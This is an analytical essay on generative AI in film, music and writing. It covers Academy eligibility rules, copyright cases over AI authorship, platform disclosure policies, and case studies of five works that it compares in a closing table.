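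According to El Khyat's *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (2026), the producer, Edward Saatchi, argues that AI was a creative tool and didn't replace human creativity. The word "any" in the definition gives him some support. Computer animators don't draw every frame either. They set a character's main poses, and software fills in the movement between them. Pixar's *Elemental* used a machine-learning method called neural style transfer for its fire characters, according to Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don’t Give Gifts* (2026). The same article notes that London's film credits animation leads and designers, and calls the branch's definition too vague.

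The Academy's ruling looks right, because its definition concerns who creates the movement. An animator's poses largely fix how a character moves, and the animator can correct a single finger. London's crew prompts for a shot and throws away the bad versions. It may choose with great care, but it is choosing among movements that a model produced.

To qualify for the Academy's animated feature award, a film must include animation of its main subjects for at least 75 per cent of its running time, a rule that has disqualified hybrids such as *Yogi Bear* and *The Smurfs*. If generated movement doesn't count as animation, a film could perhaps use it for up to a quarter of its length and still qualify. The Academy hasn't said whether it will apply the rule this way.

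*Grimes is starring in an AI-generated movie* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Saatchi and London plan to appeal. The previous year's rules barred appeals, but the Academy has changed its mind before. In 2022 it rejected Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½* for using too much live action. Linklater wrote a letter of appeal, which No Film School published, and his team argued that under 20 per cent of the film used rotoscoping, in which artists trace filmed footage. The film then appeared on the Academy's final list, *Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category*.

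Linklater could win by correcting a fact about his film. Fable agrees with the Academy about how a model made the pictures, so it has the harder task of changing the Academy's reading of "human means". Fable has also entered its film for directing, adapted screenplay and visual effects, where the general rule about AI tools applies and the film can still win. Voters could therefore honour as visual effects the same generated images that the Animation Branch refused to consider as animation. That is odd but not contradictory, because ineligibility as animation is not a judgement on a film's quality or on whether it is a film.

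The Academy may have a harder decision to make about acting. The musician Grimes recorded the lines for a small role, and AI supplied the character's face and movement. Popular AI asks who should get credit for the look the character gives before walking out. A rule about roles "performed by humans" doesn't settle how much of a role a human must perform.

### Copyright and control

When someone tries to register a generated work, the US Copyright Office has to decide whether a person is its author. In a January 2025 report, it concluded that prompts alone, with the models then available, do not give a person enough control to be the author of the result. The Office treated prompts as instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. In its view, rewriting a prompt many times doesn't help, because each attempt leaves the result to chance again, and choosing one result doesn't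 make someone its author.

A person can still have copyright in what they add to a generated work, including their own drawing if it remains visible in the output, their changes to the output, and their arrangement of generated parts. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text and arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic illustrated with the image model Midjourney, but not the individual pictures.

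In the leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his program, the "Creativity Machine", as its author. A federal court ruled against him in 2023, calling human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright". An appeals court agreed unanimously in March 2025, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But Thaler had said that he played no part in making the picture, so the courts didn't have to decide whether careful prompting can make a person the author.

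Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a Midjourney picture that won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The Copyright Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the generated parts, and in 2024 he sued in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, asking a federal court in Colorado to overturn the refusal. A ruling for Allen would mean that extensive prompting can amount to authorship, while a ruling against him would confirm the Office's view but wouldn't necessarily apply to tools that give finer control.

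The Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite conclusion in November 2023. A man surnamed Li had used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman and posted it online, and a blogger used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li's prompts and settings reflected his aesthetic choices, and awarded him 500 yuan, about 70 dollars. Chinese courts still expect evidence, and in 2025 a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect generated pictures of a butterfly-shaped chair because their maker couldn't produce records of how she had developed them.

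British law uses a different test. Since 1988, the author of a computer-generated work has been the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". That description seems to fit a film producer better than a painter. It could cover a website manager who typed "lighthouse at dusk" as a prompt, though the UK Intellectual Property Office has said it is unsure whether the law fits modern generative AI.

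### Does copyright's purpose extend to generated work?

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that all such attempts to find an owner start from the wrong premise. He holds that works belong to the public by default and that copyright is an exception somebody has to justify. He concludes that none of the three usual justifications covers raw output, meaning whatever the model returns before a person changes it.

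The utilitarian justification for copyright is that people will make more works if they can stop others from copying them. This justification is weak for raw AI output, because generating a work costs almost nothing, and people already upload huge numbers of generated songs without much prospect of US copyright. It is stronger for an expensive feature film like *Hell Grind*, whose backers may want to know that a rival can't reuse the shots.

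Another justification, which goes back to John Locke, is that people deserve rights in what they have worked to make. Allen's 600 prompts and the hours Kévin Mendiboure spent on *Catacombs* were both work. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. The third justification, which scholars associate with Hegel, is that a work extends its maker's personality. Leckie's hand-painted images for *Even After (Prelude)* do this much better than raw output from a one-line prompt.

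Elmahjub's conclusions depend on his claim that a model's statistical guesses break the causal chain between what a person intends and what appears. He writes that a painter never leaves the brush to finish the picture by itself. Some artists come close, however. Jackson Pollock couldn't have known where every drip of paint would land, and John Cage left notes to chance. The Copyright Office considered the Pollock comparison in 2025 and answered that Pollock still chose the colours, the layers and where each addition went.

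Elmahjub also relies heavily on randomness, which is a weaker argument. A user can often fix the starting noise and settings so that the same prompt returns the same picture, but doing so wouldn't make the user any more of an author. His better point is that a person who can't foresee the picture hasn't decided what it will look like. That point could become weaker as tools improve, and it already applies less well to prompts with detailed reference images than to "Seascape, Turner style", one of his examples.

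Elmahjub accepts that human contributions to a generated work may deserve protection, so in practice his position is close to the Copyright Office's. Neither position implies that generated work isn't art. Duchamp didn't design his bottle rack, and choosing to exhibit it gave him no copyright in its shape. Copyright protects the form of a work, so it gives very little to an artist whose contribution is mostly an idea, as Boris Eldagsen's was with *The Electrician*.

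### Music and books

The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, considers the human and AI-generated parts of a work separately, as the Copyright Office does. Since 2023 it has required a human contribution that is "meaningful" and relevant to the category. A song with human lyrics and a generated voice could compete for songwriting but not for vocal performance. Work made with AI assistance can still win. The Beatles' "Now and Then", whose makers used machine learning to separate John Lennon's voice from an old demo tape, won a Grammy in 2025.

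Music charts differ on whether to include AI-generated songs. In November 2025, an AI-generated country act, Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads. Two months later, Sweden's record industry kept a popular, mainly AI-generated song by "Jacub" off the national chart. Both decisions make sense, because a chart of what is selling should include everything that sells, while one that promotes a country's musicians can reasonably require that a musician made the song. But because of the exclusion, Sweden's chart no longer shows which songs people play most.

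Platforms differ in a similar way. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, said in January 2026 that it would remove music made wholly or substantially with AI, and that it could act on suspicion alone. Its customers pay partly to support a person, so the origin of the music is part of what they are buying. Spotify's listeners often just want a soundtrack. Its September 2025 policy targeted voice clones and mass uploads, and included credits where artists could say how they had used AI. Deezer is between the two. It keeps fully generated music available but doesn't promote it, and in October 2026 it gave listeners a setting to filter such music out.

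Amazon requires people who self-publish books to tell it about any text that a model wrote, even if the text was heavily edited afterward. They don't have to declare using a model to brainstorm or to correct the author's own text. Amazon doesn't show these disclosures to readers, which may be why none of the novels that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied disclosed whether it contained AI text. Amazon has also capped how many new books one account can publish in a day, which limits the number of new books without requiring Amazon to determine who wrote them.

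### How the rules fail

Most of these rules depend on people telling the truth. An Oscar entrant who generates a screenplay with AI and retypes it leaves no trace of the AI in the film. The Academy may ask for more information, but it needs a reason to, and a plausible draft from a well-known writer probably won't raise suspicion.

Detection software helps less than its accuracy figures suggest. Suppose a story prize receives 1,000 entries, of which 50 are generated, and a detector catches 97 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the human stories. It will flag about 48 generated stories and 9 or 10 human ones, so roughly one accused writer in six is innocent. If half the generated stories come from a model trained on a single author's books, of which Pangram caught only 3 per cent in the prose test, the detector misses half the generated stories, and more than a quarter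 of the accused are innocent. A jury can ask for drafts when a story is flagged, but it shouldn't disqualify anyone because of the flag.

On a large platform, even a tiny error rate affects many people. Deezer receives about 95,000 tracks a day that it doesn't class as AI-generated. If its software wrongly labelled one human track in a thousand, about 95 tracks a day would lose their recommendations. Samantha Shokin's dispute with YouTube shows how hard it can be to get a person to review an automated mistake.

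Rules can also penalise honesty. Suppose a musician would lose 200 dollars' worth of plays by declaring that a song is AI-generated, and 1,000 dollars if a platform caught them hiding it. Hiding it would save them money on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. Listeners' reactions add to the loss from declaring, since Edelblum and Poe found listeners less willing to replay or share songs labelled as AI.

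Something similar happened with *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Copyright Office first registered the whole comic, then reopened the case after learning from the artist's social media posts that she had used Midjourney. Zack London says he doesn't want to hide his film's use of AI, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), and the film's openness made the Academy's decision easy. Saatchi now presents the film to cinemas as "animation" and as "human-made". Both descriptions are partly defensible, but a cinema manager who heard only those would have little idea how the images were made.

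A body that only wants to know whether AI was used can encourage honesty by penalizing lies heavily and not penalizing disclosure. The stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied came close, since it sold labelled generated images at the same price as others and could close the accounts of artists who lied. Prizes for human writing can't do this, because they have to disqualify entrants who admit to using AI. They can ask finalists for dated drafts and an interview, which takes a few hours for ten writers but isn't feasible for Deezer, which has 90,000 uploaders a day.

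## Five works put through the questions

An awards body only has to answer the question its rule covers, but a juror or editor judging one work needs to answer all seven: whether it meets a definition of art, whether it is content, how much a person chose, whether anyone meant something by it, how good it is, how people use it and what it does to the market. Two films, a band and a short story show how much the answers differ among generated works. A piece of background music recorded by people shows which answers don't depend on AI.

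### *Gods Don't Give Gifts*

Zack London's science-fiction film opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. London's team made every image with generative AI, according to CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026). The film tells four connected stories about a future in which people have rebuilt their bodies and minds with technology. In one, Grimes plays a character London's team created for her, a bored aristocrat who visits a dealer in the slums, according to Takahashi's *Grimes will star in AI film coming to theaters* (2026). London told Takahashi that the stories follow people who use strange tools to satisfy primal needs while body and mind drift apart.

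People did much of the rest of the work. Camp (2026), in *First Theatrical AI Movie 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Just Premiered*, counts a team of 31, including a co-writer, voice actors, composers, editors, animators and foley artists, who perform sound effects by hand. According to Inquisitr's *AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' opens in Los Angeles theater* (2026), London said the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year and that it wasn't a matter of clicking a button "and out came a movie". If all 31 had worked those hours for 50 weeks, the total would be 93,000 hours, but the true figure is probably much lower, since voice actors rarely work on one film for a year.

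The film takes a view of its subject, as Danto requires, since London told CBS News that the team was "using AI to kind of critique AI". It also satisfies Levinson, because he made it for people to watch as they watch other films. It isn't content by the three tests either. London's followers wouldn't accept a different science-fiction film in its place, it wasn't made to fill a gap in a schedule, and its producer, Edward Saatchi, says he wants audiences to "be moved emotionally in the cinema". A sceptic could answer that Fable needed some AI film to be first into American cinemas and that another would have done. Another film might have suited Fable's business plan, but it wouldn't have satisfied the audience.

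Intention is also fairly clear, because the satire is in the stories, and a viewer doesn't need an interview to find it.

There is little evidence of the film's quality. Camp found no reviews by critics two days after the opening, and the audience reviews were mixed. One reviewer called the film boring, badly written and illogical. Another praised the voice actors and thought that people who called it slop had missed the point. The most useful review came from someone who loves AI content and found the film mostly beautiful, but felt sleepy because the story was lacking. Dislike of AI can't explain that criticism, and if it is right, the fault is in the story, which people wrote. Camp warns that nobody can confirm that these reviewers attended a screening. Stereogum's *Of Course Grimes Is In The First AI Film To Screen* (2026) mocked the film a month before it opened, so it can only have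 been judging the idea.

As for use, cinema audiences give the film their attention, though many more people have come across it in a feed. Saatchi told Takahashi that the trailer had 16 million views. Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, calls the release a possible test of how receptive audiences are to generated films. One week in one city is little evidence of demand, so that test will mostly have to wait until the film opens widely on 22 January 2027.

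The effect on other makers depends on what would have happened without the model. London says the images would have been "prohibitively expensive" to make any other way, and *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports that he presents AI as a way for small teams to put more on screen. If he is right, the film gave work to 31 people without taking it from anyone. If Fable would otherwise have found the money for a conventional animated feature, which often employs several hundred people, many people lost work they would have had. Either way, artists whose pictures were used to train the model could object that they weren't asked.

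Two careful judges could agree on all this and still disagree about the film over the question of choice. One might say that people wrote, performed, scored and cut the film, and that the pictures serve a story somebody wanted to tell. The other might say that a film is mostly what happens on the screen, and that London's crew picked the characters' gestures from whatever the model returned. Seeing rejected shots and earlier versions would reduce the disagreement. It would also help to know what the animators did, since all the images came from a model and none of these accounts explains the animators' part. But even with a full record of the production, the judges might still disagree about how much a script matters compared with a gesture.

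### *Sanxingdui: Future Past*

Sanxingdui is a Bronze Age site in Sichuan, famous for its huge bronze masks. In the film, an archaeologist must save a future world that AI has enslaved. The Chinese company Bona Film Group released it on 23 October 2026, six weeks before London's film opened. The A.V. Club's *China's first fully AI movie fails to generate an audience* (2026) gives the film's length as 100 minutes and repeats Bona's claim that more than 100 people worked on it for over two years.

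The film cost 1.5 million dollars and had taken about 180,000, or 12 per cent of that, by 26 October. If a ticket cost about six dollars, some 30,000 people in China saw it. The A.V. Club reports that it opened on 10,000 screens and averaged 20 dollars on each. That would come to 200,000 dollars, more than the film took in four days, so at least one of those figures is wrong, but the cinemas were clearly almost empty.

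A feature film made for a paying audience meets most of the definitions as easily as *Gods Don't Give Gifts* does. It is harder to say how much of the film people chose. Two years of work by 100 people implies many decisions, but the characters, actors and backgrounds are all generated, and Bona's claim doesn't show who decided what. A juror would need the script drafts and shot records to find out.

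The intention behind the film is also less certain than London's. Both films use AI to tell a story about the dangers of AI, but London says openly that his criticizes AI. Ganglani quotes Bona's chief operating officer, Jiang Defu, defending his company's film by saying that Bona was "the first to try it", the first to get a release permit and the first to face an audience. Those remarks explain why Bona released a generated film, but not why it told this story. The writers may well have meant to say something about the past and the future, and a viewer could find it in the film without Jiang's help.

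His remarks do matter to the question of content, and careful judges are likely to disagree about it. One could say that Bona wanted a first, and that any competent generated feature would have served. Another could reply that a company rushing to fill a slot doesn't spend two years on an archaeologist and a Bronze Age site. Both apply the replacement test correctly, but the first asks whether the film was replaceable for Bona and the second whether it was replaceable for its makers, so they should say which they mean. The film may also have been replaceable for the 30,000 people who went, if they bought tickets out of curiosity to see what a generated film looked like.

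Reports about the film are poor evidence of its quality. One user of the Chinese social media site Xiaohongshu wrote that it "totally traumatized me". Another was positive, but praised AI films in general for being cheap and free to tell any story. The A.V. Club calls it slop in an article that describes its premise and takings but none of its scenes.

People who stayed away from the film didn't use it at all, even as background. But Stanley Rosen, a University of Southern California professor who studies Chinese film, told Ganglani that such films may find a place on streaming services, where somebody could play *Sanxingdui* while cooking. It would then be used as background, though the film itself would be unchanged.

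The film can't have taken many customers from other films. Its effect on the people who worked on it may be a larger concern. If 100 people had worked on it full time for two years and the whole budget had gone to their pay, each would have earned 7,500 dollars a year. This makes The A.V. Club's description of them as "underpaid" plausible but doesn't prove it, since many may have worked on the film only briefly.

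### What a flop or a rejection can prove

Bona's film lost nearly all its money, and the Academy ruled London's ineligible for the animated feature Oscar. Neither fact shows that generated films aren't art, though people have used both as evidence.

None of the six definitions mentions ticket sales. *Citizen Kane* lost money when it first came out in 1941, and it was as much an artwork then as it is now. The A.V. Club draws a comparison with *Niu Lai*, an animated film that Xin Yumeng and his mother, Sun Lifang, made for 200 dollars. It has taken 10 million, helped by jokes about how silly it looks. The A.V. Club concludes that people enjoy strange work by other people even when it is rough, and sometimes because it is rough. That is a fair point about what audiences like, but taking about 55 times as much money as *Sanxingdui* does not make *Niu Lai* more of an artwork.

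The flop is much stronger evidence about demand than about merit, because nearly everyone who stayed away had only a poster, a trailer or the fact that AI made the film to judge it by. Rosen doubts that audiences would go to a generated film unless it matched *Avatar* or *Ne Zha 2*, but most films made with cameras fall short of that too.

Dickie's definition gives institutions more weight than sales, but one academy's animation branch is only a small part of the artworld. A film that plays to paying audiences has been presented to a public whether or not it can win a particular prize. In 1863 the jury of the Paris Salon rejected Manet's *Le Déjeuner sur l'herbe*, and he showed it that year at an exhibition of refused works. After the ruling, Saatchi told reporters that it was "up to the Academy where AI fits", and he is right about the Academy's own categories.

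Official acceptance proves just as little about whether a film is art, because it concerns who may see the film. The Motion Picture Association, which classifies films for American cinemas, gave *Gods Don't Give Gifts* an R rating. It had never rated an AI film before, according to Cartoon Contender. The Chinese authorities gave Bona a release permit.

### The Velvet Sundown

In June 2025 two albums of soft, 1970s-style rock appeared on Spotify under the name The Velvet Sundown, and a third followed in July. The band's profile named four musicians and showed pictures of them that looked AI-generated. Nobody could find a concert or an interview. Reddit users asked why the band kept turning up in their recommendations, and Deezer's detection software flagged the albums as AI music. The band had about 500,000 monthly listeners at the end of June and more than a million within a couple of weeks,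 so a good part of its audience arrived while newspapers were asking whether the band was real.

A man calling himself Andrew Frelon posed as the band's spokesman and at first denied that it used AI. He then told *Rolling Stone* that the band was an "art hoax" made partly with the song generator Suno, and finally admitted that he had no connection to the band. On 5 July the band's Spotify profile changed. The new text, which gave no names, described a "synthetic music project guided by human creative direction" and an "ongoing artistic provocation" about authorship and identity.

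The songs are music, so they are art under Lopes's rule, and probably under Beardsley's clause about types too. Whether they were content depends on the date. In June, someone who heard "Dust on the Wind" between two real songs of the period would have lost nothing if another soft-rock track had taken its place. By July, people were looking for this band in particular because it was a fake, so another band could not have replaced it.

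"Human creative direction" could mean anything from one prompt per song to months of revision. Three albums in about six weeks suggests that the work went quickly, unless the songs were ready beforehand. If the makers ever came forward, their project files could answer the question of choice, but two careful judges would still disagree about intention.

One judge would believe The Velvet Sundown's makers when they call the band a provocation. The invented musicians would then be part of a work about how little listeners check, and the band's success on Spotify would be the point. Boris Eldagsen did something similar with *The Electrician*, and a few choices can be enough when a work is about those choices. The other judge would object that Eldagsen came forward himself and refused the prize, while The Velvet Sundown's makers called the band a provocation only after other people had caught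 them. Ekfat, the Icelander who doesn't exist, also has an invented biography, and nobody calls him a provocation. Under Cao's conditions, a reason counts only if it changed something while the work was being made, so the second judge is right to ask for a note or message from before the exposure. Without one, the provocation looks like an excuse, though the makers may still be telling the truth.

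Whether the makers were honest is a separate question. They presented four people who don't exist, and listeners who objected to that had a complaint that would be equally valid against session players hiding behind invented names.

Listeners didn't hear much wrong with the songs, which are smooth and rather alike. Like any monthly figure on Spotify, the listener count doesn't measure how many people listened attentively.

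The money is small. Suppose each of a million listeners played three tracks in a month and Spotify paid a third of a cent per play. The makers would earn about 10,000 dollars. Spotify pays out more than 10 billion dollars a year, so that is roughly a thousandth of one per cent of a month's payments. Other musicians would not notice one such band, but they would notice 50,000 if people played them all as much.

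### OpenAI's story about grief

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X a short story by an unreleased model trained for creative writing. He said this was the first time something written by AI had really struck him. His prompt was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief". Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to its own making. *The Guardian* published the story the next day.

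The narrator is a chatbot. A woman called Mila, who has lost someone called Kai, types to it in the hope of hearing his voice again. Her visits become rarer and then stop. The narrator keeps breaking off to admit that it invented Mila, picked her name for its associations in the training data, and has no way to miss her.

This short story is the only one of the five works for which the definitions themselves lead to different answers. Tolstoy would exclude it because nobody was passing on a feeling they had lived through. Beardsley's definition includes it because it belongs to a type of work that people typically write to provide the kind of experience he had in mind. Under Levinson's definition, the answer depends on what Altman intended. If he posted the story for people to read as they read other fiction, that may be enough, but he could also have been showing what the model could do,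 as a piano salesman does when he plays a few bars.

That possibility makes the story look like content from OpenAI's point of view, since another story of the same quality would have advertised the model just as well. But readers quoted particular sentences and argued over them, so they weren't treating it as content.

The prompt has 11 words and the story a little over 1,000, so the prompt's share is about 1 per cent, the same as in Chiang's example. Altman didn't say how many stories he had read before picking this one. The narrator mentions an instruction to be original, which isn't in the prompt Altman posted. Either the model made it up, or the posted prompt wasn't everything the model had been given. Anyone who wanted to credit Altman with more than selecting the story would need to know which.

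In *The Guardian*, the novelist Jeanette Winterson found the story beautiful and moving for "its understanding of its lack of understanding", and suggested thinking of AI as "alternative intelligence". She thought the story was worth reading because something other than a human being had described not being human.

But the narrator's confession is poor evidence of any understanding. A model trained on decades of stories about robots who can't feel, and asked for metafiction about AI and grief, would probably produce a narrator who says it can't grieve, whether or not the model understood the words. The story could still be moving, just as people cry over Hamlet's father without believing he is real.

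Other readers were much harsher. TechCrunch compared the writing to that of the annoying kid in a high-school fiction club, and the novelist Nick Harkaway found it elegant but empty. The prose does strain for effect, as when the narrator describes the taste of a Thursday. Its most admired phrase, in which the narrator calls itself a "democracy of ghosts", appears in Vladimir Nabokov's 1957 novel *Pnin*. The phrase describes a language model remarkably well, which partly justifies its use. But readers can assume that a novelist who borrows from Nabokov expects some of them to recognize it, and nobody seems to have had that expectation here. The model may have reproduced words that appeared often in its training data.

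Careful judges can disagree about the story's quality because they may be grading different things. A judge who reads it blind would probably see an overwritten piece of student metafiction with a few striking lines, and would take the machine narrator as a fictional device, like a narrator who is a dog or a dead person. For a second judge, who knows that a model wrote it, the sentences about being unable to remember Mila are close to literally true of their source. If he gives the story credit for that, he is judging the words together with their history, as Vlaad does, while the first judge is judging only the words. In the label experiments, telling people that AI made a work generally lowered their ratings or left them unchanged, but here it raised Winterson's. If both judges marked the story blind and then again with the facts, they would see which part of their disagreement is about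 the sentences.

People read the story closely. Altman released it for free, so it took no sales from anybody. It mattered to the market as a demonstration, and some novelists worried about the thousands of stories that could follow from a model trained on books like theirs.

### A track from a mood playlist

The last work is a composite of the commissioned recordings that Pelly described. It is two and a half minutes of piano, bass and brushed drums, made without AI and placed on a playlist for concentrating. Musicians recorded it in one take, in a session that produced about fifteen recordings, and the company released it under an invented name.

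Every note came from a person, so the track does far better on choice than The Velvet Sundown or the grief story, but it does no better on anything else that people usually hold against generated music. Any other track from that session could replace it. The company ordered it to fill a place on a playlist and needs only that nobody skips it. It is therefore the only one of the five that is plainly content on all three tests. The players intended it to be pleasant and to go unnoticed, but that intention would not put a listener in touch with anyone. The artist's name is as false as The Velvet Sundown's.

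Now suppose the company replaces the musicians with a song generator and gets a track that listeners can't tell from the old one. The new track has the same purpose, so it is still content, and a blind judge would give it the same mark. The answer to the question about choice changes almost completely. Part of the market effect changes too, since the musicians lose their fee and the generator may have been trained on recordings like theirs. The harm to better-known artists stays the same, because the cheap human tracks had already replaced Eno's on the playlist.

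Anyone who objects to the generated track because it is bland, anonymous or made for half-asleep listeners should therefore object to the human one too. Objecting because no musician chose the notes, or because the musicians weren't paid, is a complaint about the machine, or at least about the company that switched to it.

Two careful judges could still disagree about the human track if they had different uses in mind, and each could be right by their own standard. One would play it twice, find nothing new the second time, and call it poor music. The other would say that the track is meant for concentrating, so it is good if it helps people concentrate.

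### The answers side by side

| Question | *Gods Don't Give Gifts* | *Sanxingdui: Future Past* | The Velvet Sundown | OpenAI's grief story | Mood-playlist track (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it meet a definition of art? | Yes, most of them | Yes, most of them | Yes, as music; others depend on intention | Definitions disagree | Yes, as music |
| Is it content? | No | Perhaps for Bona | In June 2025 yes, by July hardly | For OpenAI, not for readers | Yes, on all three tests |
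| How much did people choose? | Script, voices, music and editing; images by selection | Probably a lot, with no breakdown | Unknown | An 11-word prompt and perhaps a selection | Every note, quickly |
| Did anyone mean something by it? | Yes, a satire on technology | Unclear | The makers say so, after exposure | Only Altman, in posting it | To be pleasant and unnoticed |
| How good is it? | Mixed audience reviews, no critics yet | Little usable evidence | Competent pastiche | Sharply disputed | Competent, nothing to discover |
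| How do people use it? | Cinema, and a trailer in feeds | Hardly anyone saw it | Mostly playlists, then curiosity | Close reading | Background |
| What does it do to the market? | Depends on whether it would exist without AI | Few sales lost elsewhere; doubtful pay | Negligible alone | None alone; a demonstration | Displaces named artists |
| Which question divides careful judges? | Choice | Content | Intention | Quality | Use |
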